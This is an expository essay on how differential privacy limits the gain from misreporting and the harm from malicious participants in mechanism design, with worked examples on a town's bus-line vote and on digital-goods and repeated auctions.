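# Differential privacy as a deterrent to misreporting and malicious agents in multi-agent systems

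## How randomness limits what one agent can change

A randomised procedure is differentially private when changing one participant's input can alter the probability of any result only slightly. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues set out this definition for statistical databases in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). In their setting, a trusted server computes a statistic, adds random noise and publishes the noisy result. Readers learn about the population but hardly anything about any one person in it.

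In a multi-agent system, many agents (people, or programs acting for them) feed information into a shared outcome. Designers of these systems also use the same property to deter false reports and sabotage. An agent whose report hardly changes the outcome has little to gain by lying and can do little damage. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) made the point about lying in work on auctions. Later work applies the idea to car charging, spectrum sharing and groups of learning programs. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) surveys these uses and notes a drawback they share: the results are only approximately optimal, meaning they fall short of the best possible by a limited amount.

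### A bus line and a hundred reports

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bus line. A hundred agents, each a program acting for one household, report the share of working days on which their household would ride. Each report is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can check. The town builds the line if the mean exceeds 0.5.

One household would never ride, so its true number is 0, but it owns the shop beside the planned stop and would profit from the passing trade. The other 99 numbers add up to 49.5. If the shopkeeper's agent truthfully reports 0, the mean is 0.495 and the town is certain not to build, but a false report of 1 raises the mean to 0.505 and makes building certain.

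An agent in this position is pivotal, meaning that its report alone decides the outcome. Most agents are not pivotal most of the time. If the other numbers had added up to 30, no report from the shopkeeper could have changed the outcome. But the shopkeeper rarely knows the other numbers in advance, and under this rule an exaggerated report never hurts a household that wants the line. Households in favour therefore have a reason to send 1, and those against have a reason to send 0. Once enough of them do this, the mean no longer measures how many people would ride.

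### Lying for gain and lying to do harm

The shopkeeper's agent is misreporting, which means it gives false information to gain from the outcome. A malicious agent gives false information to harm others or the system, whether or not it gains. For example, someone with a grudge against the town council might control one of the hundred programs and send a 1 just to make the town waste money on an empty bus.

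Game theorists have for some time modelled the malicious agent separately from the self-interested one. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) says malicious agents gain utility from the system's poor performance or from other people's losses. It also recalls the price of malice, a measure of how much a system of self-interested agents deteriorates when malicious ones join it. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), players share resources that slow down as more players use them, and each player is selfish with some probability and malicious otherwise. The malicious type tries to maximise the social cost, defined there as a weighted average of the selfish types' delays.

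The two lies look the same to the town, a 1 where the truth was 0. Work on differential privacy often fails to distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, describe a scheme for charging electric cars as a defence against malicious users, although these users misstate their needs to get a better deal. The distinction matters because a self-interested agent will stop lying once the effort, risk or discomfort outweighs the gain. A malicious agent wants the damage itself, so reducing the damage may not stop the attempt, and the designer can only cap the harm.

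### The definition

Write x for the full list of reports and x′ for the same list with one agent's report replaced by another. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every list x, every agent, every replacement report and every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

The number ε is the privacy parameter. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, one agent can raise the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A probability of 0.40 can therefore rise to at most about 0.442. Exchanging x and x′ gives the lower limit, about 0.362. A smaller ε leaves each agent less influence and requires more randomness.

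The inequality must hold for every list, so it requires no assumptions about what the other agents will report or whether they are honest. It also rules out almost every procedure that uses no randomness. In the bus example, the probability of a yes is 0 on one list and 1 on the neighbouring list, and no finite ε allows that ratio. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) point out in the journal version of their paper that a procedure without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it returns the same result for every input.

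The journal version compares databases in which one record is present or absent, while the 2006 paper compares lists in which one entry differs. Replacing an entry amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a procedure that is ε-private in the journal's sense is 2ε-private for replacements. The calculations below use the replacement version because it is the natural one for lying agents. A looser form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, is also common. It adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows rare events that break the strict limit.

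Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Many procedures can satisfy it for the same task and ε, and some are much more accurate than others. Most procedures used in practice are built from two constructions.

### Adding noise to a number

The Laplace mechanism suits numerical results. It starts from the sensitivity of the computed quantity, which is the largest change that one participant's input can make in it. In the bus example a household can change its number by at most 1, so it can change the mean of a hundred numbers by at most 0.01. The mechanism then adds a random number Y from the Laplace distribution with scale b = sensitivity/ε, whose density is

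h(y) = (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b).

The Laplace distribution is symmetric and sharply peaked, with mean 0 and standard deviation √2 · b, where b is the scale. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The noise then exceeds 0.1 in size about 37% of the time and 0.3 about 5% of the time.

This curve was chosen because its height falls by a constant factor per unit of distance. If a false report moves the true mean by 0.01, the whole curve shifts by the same amount. The old and new heights at any point then differ by a factor of at most e^(0.01/b) = e^0.1, which satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0.1.

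The town now compares the noisy mean with 0.5. This last step needs no further randomness, because anything computed from a differentially private result, without using the reports again, is differentially private with the same ε. Dwork and colleagues call this closure under postprocessing.

If the shopkeeper's agent reports truthfully, the mean is 0.495 and the town builds when the noise exceeds 0.005, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−0.05), or about 0.476. If the agent reports 1, the probability is about 0.524. The lie, which changed the decision from no to yes without noise, now raises the probability of a yes by 0.049. The noise density peaks at 1/(2b) = 5, so moving the mean by 0.01 cannot shift the probability by more than 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

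With noise, the pivotal agent can no longer decide the outcome alone, but every agent has a small influence on it, including those who had none before. For example, if the other numbers add up to 30, the shopkeeper's lie moves the mean from 0.30 to 0.31 and raises the chance of a yes from about 0.068 to 0.075.

The town pays for this in wrong decisions. Suppose everyone is honest and the true mean is 0.55, so that the line ought to go ahead. The noise falls below −0.05 with probability ½ · e^(−0.5), and the town wrongly turns the line down about 30% of the time. Other values of ε move both figures:

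| ε | Noise scale | Shift in the chance of a yes from the pivotal lie | Chance of a wrong decision when the true mean is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.3% |

At ε = 0.01 the decision is close to a coin toss. The general reason, given by Dwork and colleagues, is that when ε is much smaller than one over the number of participants, even changing every report hardly changes the result, so the result carries almost no information about the group.

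The conflict eases as the number of agents grows. With a thousand households instead of a hundred, the sensitivity of the mean drops to 0.001 and the noise scale at ε = 0.1 drops to 0.01. If the true mean is 0.55, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 30% to about 0.3%, while a pivotal liar still shifts the probability of a given decision by at most 0.05. This is why nearly all the positive results in this field concern large groups.

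Some threshold rules need no noise to keep agents honest. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, describe an election between two candidates in which A wins if A's votes exceed B's votes plus a Laplace draw. Whatever the draw, a voter who prefers A can never help A by voting for B. Leaving aside any worry about exposure, voters do best by voting honestly with or without the noise, which serves only to hide the votes. The bus line is different because the town asks for expected rides, while the household cares about something else.

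### Choosing among options at random

A noisy number is of no use when the outcome is a choice from a list. The exponential mechanism handles this case. It needs a quality score q(x, o) for each possible outcome o given the reports x, and it picks outcome o with probability proportional to

exp(ε · q(x, o) / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. Good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, and exponentially so. The 2 in the denominator is there because a changed report acts twice. It can change the weight of the chosen outcome by a factor of e^(ε/2), and it can change the sum of all the weights, by which the mechanism divides, by another e^(ε/2). The product is e^ε.

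Suppose the hundred agents vote on three routes for the bus, splitting 50, 30 and 20, and each route's score is its number of votes. One vote changes a score by at most 1. With ε = 0.1, the routes' probabilities of being chosen are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If one supporter of the leading route switches to the second, the probabilities become about 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14.

Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, proves that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), this mechanism chooses an outcome whose score is within (2Δ/ε)(ln N + t) of the best, where N is the number of options. With three routes, ε = 0.1 and t = 3, the chosen route is within 82 votes of the best with probability at least 95%. This guarantee is nearly useless with a hundred voters but excellent with a hundred thousand. The bound grows only with the logarithm of N, so a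 designer can offer many options without weakening the guarantee much.

### Why a lie gains little

A procedure is exactly truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting, and approximately truthful if no participant can gain more than a small stated amount by doing so. Differential privacy implies approximate truthfulness by a short argument that Roth credits to McSherry and Talwar.

Let u(o) be the value that one agent places on outcome o, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let x be the list in which this agent tells the truth and x′ the list in which it lies. By the definition, each outcome is at least e^(−ε) times as likely under x as under x′. Multiply by u(o), which is never negative, and add up over all outcomes:

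E(u(M(x))) ≥ e^(−ε) · E(u(M(x′))).

So the expected gain from the lie satisfies

E(u(M(x′))) − E(u(M(x))) ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · E(u(M(x′))) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε.

The second step holds because u is at most 1, and the third because e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.095.

The shopkeeper's actual gain was about half of that, 0.049. The proof uses the inequality in only one direction. Applying it also to the opposite event, that the town does not build, gives the tighter limit (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1. The looser limit is the usual one because its proof takes two lines and extends easily.

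The argument doesn't depend on payments, the shape of the agent's preferences or the honesty of the others. It does assume that the agent cares about expected value, and the size of the limit depends on the scale of the utilities. If the bus line is worth 20,000 dollars to the shopkeeper, a limit of 0.095 means 1,900 dollars, and the lie in the example brings an expected gain of 975 dollars. A designer therefore needs to know the stakes to judge whether an ε is small. For utilities from −1 to 1, which cover twice the range, Nissim and Xiao give a limit of 2(e^ε − 1), or about 0.21 at ε = 0.1.

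The theorem limits the reward for lying but does not make the truth strictly better, and by the same inequality every other report is nearly as good as the truth. An agent with some slight reason to be honest, such as the trouble of working out a profitable lie, will be honest, but the theorem does not rule out lying by an agent with a slight reason to lie.

The inequality also covers a malicious agent if u is taken as a victim's utility. When one agent switches from a true report to a false one, no other participant's expected utility can fall by more than 0.095. But the losses add up across victims. Suppose an unwanted bus line would cost each of the other 99 households one unit of utility. A saboteur who raises the chance of that line by 0.049 does only 0.049 units of expected harm to each household, but 4.8 units in total. Each victim's loss has the same limit as the shopkeeper's gain,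 but a saboteur who values the total harm has fifty or a hundred times as much reason to act as the shopkeeper.

### Several liars, and several rounds

Agents can collude. To get from the honest list to one in which k agents have changed their reports, change the reports one at a time. Each step alters the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k steps together alter it by at most e^(kε). Running the proof again with kε in place of ε limits each agent's gain from the joint lie to 1 − e^(−kε). With ε = 0.1 this gives:

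| Colluding agents | Limit on each agent's gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.86 |

In the bus example, ten agents who all send 1 instead of 0 can raise the mean from 0.45 to 0.55 and the chance of a yes from 0.30 to 0.70. The protection becomes weak once a coalition has about 1/ε members. One person who secretly runs ten of the hundred programs counts as ten agents, so the guarantee depends on how well the town controls who may take part.

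Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, observe that exactly truthful procedures generally give no guarantee against collusion, whereas differential privacy gives one that weakens at a known rate as the colluding group grows.

Repetition weakens the protection in much the same way. If a system runs several differentially private procedures on the same reports, with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the combined results are differentially private with a parameter equal to their sum. Dwork and colleagues show that this composition rule holds even when someone chooses each procedure after seeing the earlier results. If the town redraws the noise every month for ten months without collecting new numbers, the parameter for the ten decisions together is 1 and the limit on a liar's gain is again 0.63. A designer who wants a total of 0.1 must use 0.01 each month, and the table for the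 bus line shows that decisions at that level are little better than chance. The rule does let the designer predict how much protection repetition will remove. By contrast, Pai and Roth note that combining two exactly truthful procedures may produce one that is not truthful.

### When every agent receives its own answer

The bus line is one decision for everybody. Many systems instead send each agent something different, such as a route to drive or a time slot to use. Ordinary differential privacy fits these systems badly because it would require that a driver's directions hardly depend on the destination the driver typed in.

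Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced joint differential privacy to deal with this. The condition applies only to what the other agents receive. Write M₋ᵢ(x) for the results that go to everyone except agent i. The procedure is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every agent i, every list x, every x′ that differs from x only in i's report, and every set B of results for the others,

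Pr(M₋ᵢ(x) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M₋ᵢ(x′) ∈ B).

Agent i's own result may depend on i's report in any way at all.

Kearns and colleagues study a game with a mediator, a central program that collects reports from agents and suggests an action to each, but cannot force anyone to follow the suggestion. The natural plan is for the mediator to compute an equilibrium, a set of actions from which no single agent gains by departing, and to suggest to each agent its part. They show with a small example that lying to such a mediator can do harm even in a large game, where each player's action has little effect on anyone else's payoff.

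Suppose 100 people must each go to the beach or the mountains, and each enjoys a place more when more of the others are there. If everyone goes to the beach, those who prefer beaches get a payoff of 10 and those who prefer mountains get 5. If everyone goes to the mountains, the payoffs are reversed. Both arrangements are equilibria. The mediator uses a rule that favours the minority: if fewer than half report preferring the beach, it sends everyone to the beach, and otherwise it sends everyone to the mountains. With 51 mountain lovers and 49 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover claims to prefer beaches, the count becomes 50 to 50, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar's payoff rises from 5 to 10. One person's report can therefore decide where all 100 people go, even though one person's choice of destination has little effect on anyone else. The instability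 comes from the mediator's computation, so the randomness has to be added there.

Joint differential privacy is not enough to make agents honest. Consider a procedure that pays each agent whatever sum it requests. Agent i's request does not affect what the others receive, so the condition holds with ε = 0, yet every agent has an incentive to overstate. The earlier proof fails here because it needed the liar's own outcome to be stable. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) adds the requirement that the suggestions form an approximate equilibrium. A lie then barely changes what the other agents do, and the suggestion that follows a truthful report is already close to the best response to their actions, so an agent can gain little by lying. The argument assumes that the other agents report truthfully and follow their suggestions, which ordinary differential privacy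 did not require, and a malicious participant may do neither.

### Where noise changes nothing

Without the jump at 0.5 in the bus rule, the noise would no longer deter misreporting. Suppose that instead of deciding on a bus line, the town publishes the noisy mean and pays local shops a subsidy proportional to it, up to 20,000 dollars at a mean of 1. The shopkeeper's utility is then linear in the published figure. Laplace noise has mean zero, so the expected published figure equals the mean of the reports. Reporting 1 instead of 0 raises that expected figure by 0.01, worth 200 dollars, which is the same gain as without noise.

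This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a ceiling on the gain and leaves open how far below it the gain lies. Here the gain is small because the shopkeeper is one household in a hundred. The noise contributes nothing except an erratic subsidy. (If the town cuts off published figures below 0 or above 1, the gain near the middle of the range shrinks by less than 1%.)

Without noise, the probability that the town builds the line jumps from 0 to 1 when plotted against the true mean. Noise smooths this jump into a gentle slope, so a small change in the mean no longer moves the probability all the way from 0 to 1. The subsidy, however, is linear in the true mean, so adding mean-zero noise leaves the expected subsidy unchanged at every value of the mean.

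A malicious agent who wants the published average to be wrong is in the same position as the subsidised shopkeeper. Its false report biases the average by 0.01 however much noise is added, and ten such agents bias it by 0.1. If the town publishes a fresh noisy mean every day and people average the figures over a year or two, the noise gradually cancels out but the bias remains. Noise is worth adding as a deterrent when a small change in the reports can flip the outcome, but if the outcome already changes linearly with the reports, a designer who doesn't need to keep the reports private does better without noise.

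## Pricing a digital good

A film download or a piece of software costs its seller almost nothing to copy. The seller can supply everyone who wants a copy, so the main decision is the price. McSherry and Talwar used this problem as their test case when they first applied differential privacy to auctions.

Suppose that n buyers each want one copy. Buyer i values a copy at vᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the buyer knows. A buyer who gets a copy at price p gains vᵢ − p, and a buyer who gets nothing gains 0. The seller asks everyone for their values and then charges all buyers the same price. If the reports are true, a price p brings in

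R(p) = p · (number of buyers with vᵢ ≥ p).

OPT, the highest value of R(p) over all prices, is the benchmark for the seller's revenue. Roth justifies this choice with Roger Myerson's 1981 result that, if buyers' values are independent draws from one distribution, the auction with the highest expected revenue charges every winner the same fixed price. A seller who gets close to OPT on every possible list of values therefore earns about as much as one who knew the distribution in advance.

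### A best price that one buyer can move

If the seller charges whatever price maximises R on the reports, a buyer can gain by underreporting. Suppose 50 buyers value a copy at 1 and another 49 value it at 0.5. A price of 1 brings in 50 and a price of 0.5 brings in 49.5, so the seller charges 1, and the buyers who value a copy at 1 gain nothing. If one of them reports 0.5 instead, a price of 1 appears to bring in only 49, so the seller charges 0.5 and that buyer gains 0.5.

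This lie costs the seller only 0.5 in revenue, since all 99 buyers now pay 0.5. But every keen buyer has the same reason to lie, and a group can lower the price further than one buyer can. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues measure how far changing m of the N reports can lower the price under this rule.

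Adding Laplace noise to the best price would not help. In the example above, one report moved that price by 0.5, so at ε = 0.1 the noise would need a scale of at least 5, even though the price must lie between 0 and 1. Even a little noise can eliminate all revenue. If all 99 buyers valued a copy at exactly 0.5, a price of 0.50 would bring in 49.5 and a price of 0.51 would bring in nothing. McSherry and Talwar give both problems as the reason they needed a new tool, the exponential mechanism.

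### Drawing the price at random

Revenue is much more stable than the price that maximises it. At any fixed price p, one changed report alters the number of willing buyers by at most one, so it alters R(p) by at most p, which is never more than 1. Revenue therefore works as a quality score with sensitivity 1. In the version that Roth teaches, the auction runs as follows:

1. Each buyer reports a value between 0 and 1.
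2. The seller draws up a grid of possible prices: α, 2α, 3α and so on up to 1.
3. For each price on the grid, the seller computes R(p) from the reports.
4. The seller draws one price at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε · R(p) / 2).
5. Every buyer whose report is at least the drawn price gets a copy and pays that price.

With the same 99 buyers, ε = 0.1, and a price grid of only 0.5 and 1, the price is 1 with probability 0.506 if everyone is truthful. The lie lowers that probability to 0.494. The liar's expected gain is about 0.006, compared with 0.5 under the rule without randomness.

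McSherry and Talwar's original setting was a little more general because each buyer could report a demand curve, the quantity the buyer would take at each price. They assume that no buyer would spend more than 1 in total at any price, which keeps the sensitivity of revenue at 1.

### What a false report costs the liar

The drawn price is differentially private, so the auction is approximately truthful by the earlier argument. But that argument also implies that every other report is nearly as good as the truth. Roth raises this objection and shows that the auction avoids it.

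A buyer's report enters the auction in two places. It has a slight influence on the random draw of the price, and then it settles whether this buyer gets a copy at the price drawn. Once the price stands, honesty is the best policy. Reporting too low can only lose the buyer a copy worth more than its price, and reporting too high can only force the buyer to pay more than the copy is worth. So a lie may gain a little through the draw, but it can lose a lot at the sale. (Because each buyer's own purchase depends strongly on that buyer's report, the auction as a whole is jointly differentially private. Only the price satisfies the ordinary definition.)

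Suppose a larger market has 10,000 buyers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 10,000 · (1 − p) buyers will pay a price of p, so revenue is about 10,000 · p(1 − p), which peaks at 2,500 when p = 0.5. Under the rule without randomness, a well-informed buyer with a value of 0.8 can report 0.493. This removes one sale at every price above 0.493 and up to 0.8, just enough to make 0.493 the best price. The buyer still gets a copy and saves 0.007.

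If the seller now draws the price with ε = 0.1, prices are roughly normally distributed around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.032. Reporting 0.493 lowers the average price by only about 0.0003, and about 59% of the time the drawn price exceeds the report, so the buyer goes without a copy that would have been worth buying. Overall, the lie costs the buyer about 0.16.

The rule at the sale also deters some malicious agents. Suppose a saboteur who doesn't want the product reports 1 to raise the price for others. The false report raises the average price by 0.00005, which costs the roughly 5,000 other buyers 0.25 in total, but the saboteur has to pay about 0.5 for an unwanted copy. The rule fails to deter sabotage if the seller can't make people pay. A saboteur with 500 fake accounts that never pay raises the average price by 0.025 and costs the real buyers about 120 in total. The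 randomness doesn't reduce that damage, since 500 false reports would move the best price by the same 0.025 without it.

### How much revenue the seller gives up

The seller can lose revenue in two ways. First, the best price may fall between two prices on the grid. Moving down to the next grid price loses no sales and reduces revenue by at most α per sale, or αn in total. Second, the draw may miss the best price on the grid. The resulting loss is at most (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + t) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), by the general bound for the exponential mechanism with sensitivity 1 and 1/α possible prices.

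A finer grid reduces the loss from rounding in proportion to α, while the other loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Roth sets α = 1/n, which brings the rounding loss down to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), then,

revenue ≥ OPT − 1 − (2/ε)(ln n + t).

For a fixed t, this is the guarantee that the literature writes as OPT − O(log n/ε).

In the market of 10,000 buyers, OPT is about 2,500 and ln n is 9.21. A guarantee that holds with probability 99% requires t = ln 100, or 4.61. At ε = 0.1, the allowed loss is 20 × (9.21 + 4.61), or about 276, which is 11% of OPT. At ε = 0.01, the allowed loss is about 2,760, which exceeds OPT, so the bound does not guarantee any revenue. The table compares these bounds with the average revenue the auction would earn in this market.

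| ε | Limit on a buyer's gain from lying | Loss allowed by the 99% bound | Actual average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 28 | 2,499 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 276 | 2,490 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 2,763 | 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 27,631 | about 1,910 |

The auction does far better here than its guarantee. The revenue curve is flat near its peak, so drawing a price moderately far from 0.5 loses little revenue. A price of 0.45, for example, still brings in 2,475. The guarantee is lower because it must hold for every possible list of values, including those whose revenue curves have much sharper peaks. At ε = 0.01, the seller would still collect 96% of OPT on average, although the theorem guarantees no revenue at that ε.

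Choosing ε therefore means trading revenue against truthfulness, and a larger market allows a smaller ε for the same proportional loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 5% of OPT when values are evenly spread, a seller with 10,000 buyers needs an ε of about 0.22. With a million buyers, an ε of 0.003 is enough. A seller who knew that the revenue curve was flat could safely choose a smaller ε, but would then know enough about demand to have little need for the auction.

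### Comparison with an exactly truthful auction

Sellers of digital goods can also use exactly truthful auctions, in which no buyer can ever gain by lying. *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, describes several randomised auctions of this kind whose profit stays within roughly a constant factor of the profit from the best fixed price. A common design splits the buyers at random into two halves and offers each half the best price computed from the other half's reports, so a buyer's report has no effect on the price that buyer faces.

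This design suffers from sampling error. Two random halves of n people typically differ by about √n in how many would pay a given price, so the best price for one half is slightly wrong for the other. When Roth wrote his notes in 2014, the best exactly truthful auction he knew of was a 2005 design by Balcan and three co-authors, which earns OPT − O(√n). For fixed ε, the O(log n/ε) loss of McSherry and Talwar's mechanism grows far more slowly, and Roth calls the improvement exponential.

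The differentially private auction can lose its advantage if the seller wants truthfulness to improve as the market grows. Roth suggests ε = 1/√n as one choice, since the limit on the gain from lying then shrinks to zero while the ratio of revenue to OPT approaches one. But with this ε, the loss term log n/ε becomes √n · log n, which grows faster than the exactly truthful auction's √n. For a million buyers with evenly spread values, ε would be 0.001 and the 99% bound would allow a loss of about 36,800 out of an OPT of 250,000. The exactly truthful auction's loss is a constant times 1,000. The private auction's loss bound grows more slowly than √n only if ε shrinks more slowly than log n/√n.

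A seller might still prefer the random price because differential privacy limits what a small coalition can gain. In a split auction, friends who land in different halves can lower each other's prices by reporting low. Roth also stresses that the method is simple and extends to settings where buyers' preferences take more than one number to describe, where exactly truthful auctions are hard to design.

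### Buyers who come back

So far the seller has set one price once, but many real sellers set prices repeatedly and learn from earlier bids. Much online advertising, for example, is sold through repeated second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020, *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*). Sellers in these auctions raise revenue mainly through the reserve price, a minimum bid below which the seller keeps the item.

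Buyers who may return have a new reason to lie. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives the example of a seller who offers one fresh copy each day to one visitor from a large but finite pool. The price starts at 0.5, and on each later day the seller charges the fixed price that would have earned the most on the bids so far. A visitor who only cares about today has no reason to lie. But a visitor who may return will bid very low whenever today's price is above their value, since this costs them nothing and lowers later prices. If they want today's copy, they will bid exactly the current price. As a result, the price may drift towards 0.

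Huang and colleagues measure the damage by regret, which is the revenue from the best fixed price for the buyers' true values minus the revenue the seller collects over T days. Their remedy makes a lie costly on the day a buyer tells it and limits how much the buyer can gain from it later.

Underbidding hurts a buyer because the seller sometimes sets the price at random. Each day, with probability α, the seller picks a random price from a grid with spacing α. If a buyer bids more than 2α below their value, there is a roughly α² chance that the day's price lands just above the bid and the buyer misses a copy worth at least α more than its price. Such a lie therefore lowers the buyer's expected payoff by at least α³/2.

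Private learning limits the reward for lying. On the other days, the seller adds noise to each price's running total of past revenue and charges the price with the highest noisy total. If a buyer takes part on at most τ days, one false bid raises that buyer's later gains by less than 2ετ. With ε = α³/(4τ), a buyer always loses more from a large lie than they gain, so buyers keep their bids within 2α of their values.

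If the seller added fresh noise to every day's total, the required noise would grow with √T, because an early bid appears in all the later totals. Huang and colleagues instead use tree aggregation, in which the seller keeps noisy sums over blocks of days and combines them to get each total. The total for the first 14 days, for example, is the sum of the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters at most about log T blocks, and each total combines at most about log T blocks, so the required noise grows only with powers of log T.

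Huang and colleagues point out that differential privacy does not directly imply that one day's bid hardly affects the future. The definition compares two lists of bids that differ in one entry, but if a lie today changes tomorrow's price, other strategic buyers may change their bids as well, and the lists then differ in many entries. Huang and colleagues instead prove that the seller's stored totals are private with respect to today's bid, and treat everything that happens later as a computation on those totals. This works only if buyers can't see what happened on days when they were absent, so the guarantee is lost if the seller publishes the history of bids.

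Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order αT once T exceeds roughly τ/α⁴. For a fixed τ, total regret therefore grows no faster than about T^(3/4), and the average loss per day shrinks to zero. The result requires either a large market, where no buyer takes part in more than a vanishing share of the days, or impatient buyers, who discount each later purchase by a factor γ below 1. With impatient buyers, 1/(1 − γ) replaces τ, so a buyer with γ = 0.9 is about as hard to deal with as one who appears ten times. Some such condition is necessary. Huang and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Amin and co-authors that no pricing algorithm can keep regret small against a buyer who comes every day and doesn't discount the future.

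The hidden constants are large. With a million days and buyers who appear at most ten times each, ignoring constants and logarithms gives an α of 0.056, which means an average loss of around 6% of the highest possible price. But the formula for the noise then gives a scale of several hundred million, while no price can earn more than one million over the whole period, so the seller would in effect be choosing prices at random. The theorem is informative only for far longer sequences of sales.

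When several bidders a day compete for a limited number of copies, today's bid also affects who else wins and what they pay, and those bidders may react later. Huang and colleagues address this by making each day's auction jointly differentially private, so that bidders learn little about a rival's bid from their own results. With n bidders a day, each appearing at most ten times, and an accuracy of α = 0.1, their theorem requires more than 3,000 · √n copies a day, even without the logarithmic factors. Bidders compete only if there are fewer copies than bidders, so the auction needs more than ten million bidders a day.

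### Small gains from lying, or small lies

Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, study a harder problem in which the seller learns a full Myerson auction, which treats groups of bidders differently according to how each group's values are distributed. They assume that no bidder takes part in more than k rounds. They also assume that each group's values are fresh draws from a fixed distribution, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed the values to follow any pattern.

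In the simpler of their two auctions, the seller keeps a private estimate of each group's distribution and runs the Myerson auction for that estimate. If everyone else is truthful, a bidder can gain at most about 2khε in total by lying, where h is the highest possible value. With k = 10, h = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.02. The average revenue per round falls short of the optimum by 4hn²(1/√T + 1/(Tε)), times logarithmic factors, plus a small rounding loss, where n is now the number of bidders in a round. The 1/√T term is sampling error, which any seller who learns from data would face, and the 1/(Tε) term comes from the noise. The noise term is the smaller of the two when ε is above 1/√T.

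A limit on the gain from lying does not limit the size of the lies. A bidder who loses almost nothing by bidding half the true value might do so, and the seller would then learn from misleading bids. To keep bids close to true values, Abernethy and colleagues' other auction adds jointly private allocations and payments, and with a small probability it runs a strictly truthful auction that punishes low bids. They show an exact equilibrium in which each bid in round t differs from the bidder's true value by at most a small constant plus a term that shrinks like t^(−1/4). The revenue shortfall has the same form, so part of it remains however long the seller learns, unlike in the simpler auction.

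This stronger result requires the extra assumption that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next. Abernethy and colleagues defend it by arguing that a seller could hardly learn anything from bids that change erratically. That is reasonable, but it assumes something about how strategic bidders will behave, which is what the auction is meant to control.

*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) achieves exact truthfulness in equilibrium with a weaker form of privacy. Each round's choice of price or auction must be differentially private on its own, but the whole sequence of choices need not be. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that applies exponential weights to past performance, already meets this requirement. Huh and Kandasamy combine it with an occasional auction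 that penalises false reports.

The proof works backwards from the last round. There are no later rounds to influence at that point, so the penalty is enough to make the truth strictly best. Since everyone will tell the truth in the last round, a lie in the round before can affect only which auction the algorithm will choose, and privacy keeps that effect smaller than the penalty. The same step applies to each earlier round. The argument doesn't rely on secrecy, so it holds even if everyone can see all past bids.

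If buyers' effective horizons grow like T^h, with h between 0 and 1, the regret of Huh and Kandasamy's method grows like T^((1+h)/2). They calculate that the exponent for Huang and colleagues' method is (3 + h)/4. At h = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75 for Huh and Kandasamy and 0.875 for Huang and colleagues. Huh and Kandasamy also find that Abernethy and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee once the number of appearances per bidder grows with T. They caution that the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Their result covers only values from a discrete list, such as whole cents, and Huang and colleagues' analysis gives the same exponent as theirs when it is restricted to discrete values.

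Privacy isn't always the best way to handle returning buyers. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) discusses Abernethy and colleagues' work alongside Drutsa's algorithm for repeated second-price auctions. The regret of Drutsa's algorithm against strategic bidders grows only like log log T, but it assumes that each bidder's value stays the same throughout. When that holds, it is a much better choice than the private methods, which are useful when values change or different buyers come and go.

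### Recent work on learning auctions privately

A seller could in principle use the exponential mechanism to choose an entire auction instead of just a price, but there are so many possible auctions that this is far too slow. *Differentially Private Mechanism Design via Quantile Estimation* (2025) describes a faster method. The seller privately estimates a set of quantiles for each bidder's values, such as the value that 10% of the bids fall below, and builds a Myerson auction from the estimates. The auction uses the bids only through these private estimates, so no further noise is necessary.

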